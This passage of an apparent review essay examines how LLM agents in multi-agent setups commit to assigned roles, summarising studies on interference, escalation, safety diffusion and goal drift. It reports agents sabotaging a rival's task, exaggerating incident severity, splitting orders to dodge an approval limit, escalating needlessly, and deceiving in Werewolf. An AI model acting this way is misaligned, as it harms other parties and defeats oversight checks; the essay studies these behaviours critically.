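In the competitive runs, agents pursued an assigned goal beyond the limits of their assignment, much like a reviewer that rewrites code to remove its faults. In 347 of 396 cases of interference on this platform, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent. However, this is not full role commitment, because the agents had no shared goal to sacrifice. Under the competitive reward, the other agent's failure was part of each agent's assigned goal.

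The effect of listing the action is also hard to explain by commitment alone. An agent determined to win could have found the tool itself, but none did in these runs. The models were apparently responding to what the prompt listed as well as to their goal. GLM-5's zeros are weaker evidence, because it returned empty text in about a third of its calls in two of the versions. Kanchi writes that no model interfered in a smaller test in a second environment when the action was absent from the prompt, but the published results show that GLM-5 did so in one of ten runs.

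The agents also had worse prospects than the experiment's design implies. A simulation showed that both releases could meet the deadline if the agents played well, but the agent that started behind never finished its own release in 1,247 runs. The experiment therefore can't show that agents gave up an approach that would have worked for them.

The eight models differed widely in how often they interfered. In the second environment, where agents compete for resources to resolve security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in nine of ten runs when the prompt stated the consequence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of their 100 runs across both environments. About 88% of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28% concerned whose work it was, so they might go beyond their assignment if doing so seemed harmless. Opus 5.5 may also have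 recognised that it was being tested.

Kanchi then used a program to block every action on the other agent's incident. The other agent's avoidable missed deadlines fell to none, from 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue, and a few did. In one run, where a language model did the blocking, such a report caused the other agent to miss its deadline. This exaggeration is closer to the sociologists' concern than the interference was, because the agent did the damage through its own assigned work.

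### Specialists and requests beyond their authority

An agent also has to recognise when a request exceeds its authority. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) built 600 situations from public reports on aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events. In each, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the agent has to comply, refuse or escalate to a higher authority. Each request has a neutral version and three others that add urgency, authority or social pressure.

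The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in three arrangements. The table shows averages across the eight models. Escalation is needless in cases where the correct answer was to comply or refuse, and its rate is the share of those cases that were escalated.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
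| One agent decides | 59.13% | 3.79% |
| One specialist considers policy, hidden harm and oversight, then another agent decides | 59.93% | 15.75% |
| Three specialists consider one of these each, then another agent decides | 55.48% | 28.27% |

The low rate of needless escalations for a single agent is partly misleading. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B made none on their own, but they were right in only 41% and 44% of cases. The effect of adding specialists varied greatly between models. With three specialists, needless escalations rose from 7% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama-3.2-3B still made none.

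At first sight, each specialist seems to find whatever it is assigned to look for. The Oversight Specialist's only job is to judge whether a higher authority should review the request. When Sheshanarayana and Magar removed it, needless escalations fell from 42% to 23% with Phi-4, and by less with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But much of the increase seems to come from the agent that makes the final decision, which has no role that favours escalation. With Mistral-Small-24B, when only one specialist recommended escalating, this agent escalated 69.8% of the time. When only one recommended complying, it complied 0.2% of the time. A simple majority vote among the specialists would have produced fewer needless escalations for most models, which suggests that much of the increase comes from how the system combines their advice. Sheshanarayana and Magar also caution that all three specialist roles focus on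 risks. An Oversight Specialist would provide better evidence of role commitment if it demanded review in cases where the same model, asked about all three concerns, saw no need for it.

Comparing the four versions of each request shows only that wording affects the answers. A single agent gave the same answer to all four in 84% of situations, and the team with three specialists did so in 73%.

### A safety goal that belongs to no one

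In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether agents put their assigned part before the overall task. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers who each received one module. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

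The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

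Teams chose less safe compromises than single agents did. Their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. The newest and most capable models had the largest gaps on this task, which fits the prediction that role commitment might grow with ability. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so the two tasks together show no clear trend.

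To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the traces and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how far these three behaviours accounted for the single agent's advantage:

| What the calculation takes into account | Single agent's remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| Model and arrangement only | 24.1 points |
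| Also whether an agent tested the complete program | 18.4 points |
| Also whether an agent noticed harm | 16.8 points |
| Also whether an agent tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%, of the advantage. Most of the decrease comes at the last step, which suggests that the teams' main problem was failing to act on harm they had noticed. An agent that never ran the complete program would resemble March and Simon's specialist, who lacks information, while one that saw patients harmed but kept to its own module would be more like Merton's official.

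Attempts at a fix are so close to the outcome that they would predict it under almost any explanation. The model that labelled the traces also had each run's result in advance, which may have influenced its labels despite instructions not to let it. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a problem to the others. They tested different ways of assigning responsibility for safety. Making every programmer personally responsible for the whole program's safety, with orders to fix problems from any module, did not reliably close the gap in the sepsis task. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written statement of the safety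 requirements.

Adding safety to every agent's role didn't help as much as appointing a lead. The two changes should have helped about equally if agents neglected safety only because it lay outside their roles. The difference favours diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent relies on the others to handle safety, although the agents may also have kept giving their module assignments more weight than the new instruction. One could test this by giving a single agent one module and telling it that nobody else will check the program. If it still ignored the harm, the narrow assignment would be a better explanation than reliance on others.

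Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since agents that take on unassigned work can cause harm. Training or steering an agent to leave other agents' work alone might therefore make it less likely to fix a dangerous fault in another module. Their results cover only Claude models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes those models.

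*Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve a safety goal, in which a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier share a limit of 20 commands. Each agent has good reasons for the commands it runs, but together they run about three times the limit. Showing the agents the running total did not solve the problem, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. The limit belongs to no particular agent, so each may have left it to the others to run fewer commands.

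### Goal drift over long runs

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its overall goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, drifted so little that they judged their environment too simple to measure drift reliably in models of that class, and they recommended longer and more complex tasks. Their agents were fairly simple and received their goals in prompts, so the results are evidence about how long an instruction keeps its influence more than about an agent's commitment to its role.

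Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, propose an explanation much closer to the sociologists'. They say goal drift occurs when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, and cite March and Simon for the idea that agents pursue a task through such subgoals. In their multi-agent example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task, so the searchers keep revising. Shen and colleagues think the verifier gives too much weight to its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt.

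This example fits the pattern of a reviewer who is never satisfied, but it does not establish the cause. A verifier that can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one would also reject good answers. Shen and colleagues give a similar example in which a single search agent has already found the actress it needs, then makes three more searches about the same film. That agent works alone, so an agent can put a subgoal ahead of the overall task even without a specialised role.

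One proposed remedy is another agent that watches the run and can add guidance or send a message back. Researchers trained a Qwen3-8B model to do this in a team with five roles, rewarding interventions that improved the final answer. When it intervened at every handover between agents, the team's average F1 on seven question sets rose from 42.49 to 47.83. Without the training, the same model lowered the score to 35.34 and increased the number of agent turns per question from 9.2 to 24.1. Adding a supervisor can therefore cause more of the pointless revision it was supposed to prevent.

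The trained supervisor helped most with questions that require several facts. The score on one set of these questions rose from 38.8 to 56.9, but scores fell by two to four points on two of the three sets whose questions need only one fact. Shen and colleagues did not count how often the verifier wrongly rejected an answer before and after the change, so the supervisor may have corrected a one-sided verifier, or it may have pointed the searchers to facts they had missed.

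Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, makes larger claims about long runs, but they are a theoretical proposal. In 847 simulated workflows, systems that drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, while stable systems completed 87.3%. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so the statistical significance Rath reports cannot show that real systems behave this way.

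Rath's proposed index of stability does include a measure of whether agents keep to their roles. It is the mutual information between agents and the types of task they handle:

*I*(*A*; *T*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *t*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*, *t*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*t*)) ]

Here *p*(*a*, *t*) is the share of all work in which agent *a* does a task of type *t*. If a programmer and a tester each do half the work and keep to their own jobs, the value is 1 bit. If both divide their time equally between programming and testing, it is 0. The value is also 1 bit if they swap jobs completely, because the measure does not depend on which job each agent was assigned. A developer would have to compare the result with the role specifications before using it to detect role violations.

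### A direct test of role commitment

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an invented example of the kind of conflict that a direct test needs. One agent in a retail company has to keep products in stock, and another has to reduce the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays those orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, and the cash agent responds by requiring approval for orders above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The company loses money even though both agents meet their own targets.

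Researchers could test this by giving the cash agent a series of decisions with known results. For example, delaying an order might save $50 in financing costs but lose $400 in sales. The agent would know its own target and the company's aim of making a profit, see both figures, and be free to release the order. A program could calculate the lost profit, so the researchers would not need a language model to judge the agent's behaviour.

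They would then vary the role prompt. One version would give the agent only a job title, a second would add the target for reducing tied-up money, and a third would stress that target. If the agent delayed more unprofitable orders as the emphasis increased, while still reporting the $400 loss correctly, that would be good evidence of role commitment. A fourth version would add a plain instruction to put profit first. An agent that released the orders only with this instruction would probably have been unsure which goal should take priority. One that still delayed them might be committed to its role or might be keeping track of the new instruction poorly.

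The same model should also make the decisions without a role, to check that it can identify the profitable choice. The researchers could place identical decisions early and late in a long run, since an agent that begins well and gets worse may be responding to its own recent messages. They should also include the reverse conflict, in which the stock agent can order goods that will probably never sell. A model that is generally cautious with money would delay too many orders as the cash agent and make few wasteful ones as the stock agent. If it delayed too many as the cash agent but made many wasteful ones as the stock agent, general caution could not explain both mistakes.

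Existing experiments cover parts of this test. *Even More Deception* (2026) varies the agents' objectives in Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Werewolves with an individualistic objective put their own survival first and sometimes abandoned their teammates, while those with a team objective coordinated their deception. This shows that models respond to the goals they are given. But the werewolves that abandoned teammates were following their objective, so the result doesn't show which goal models favour when a role conflicts with a shared aim.
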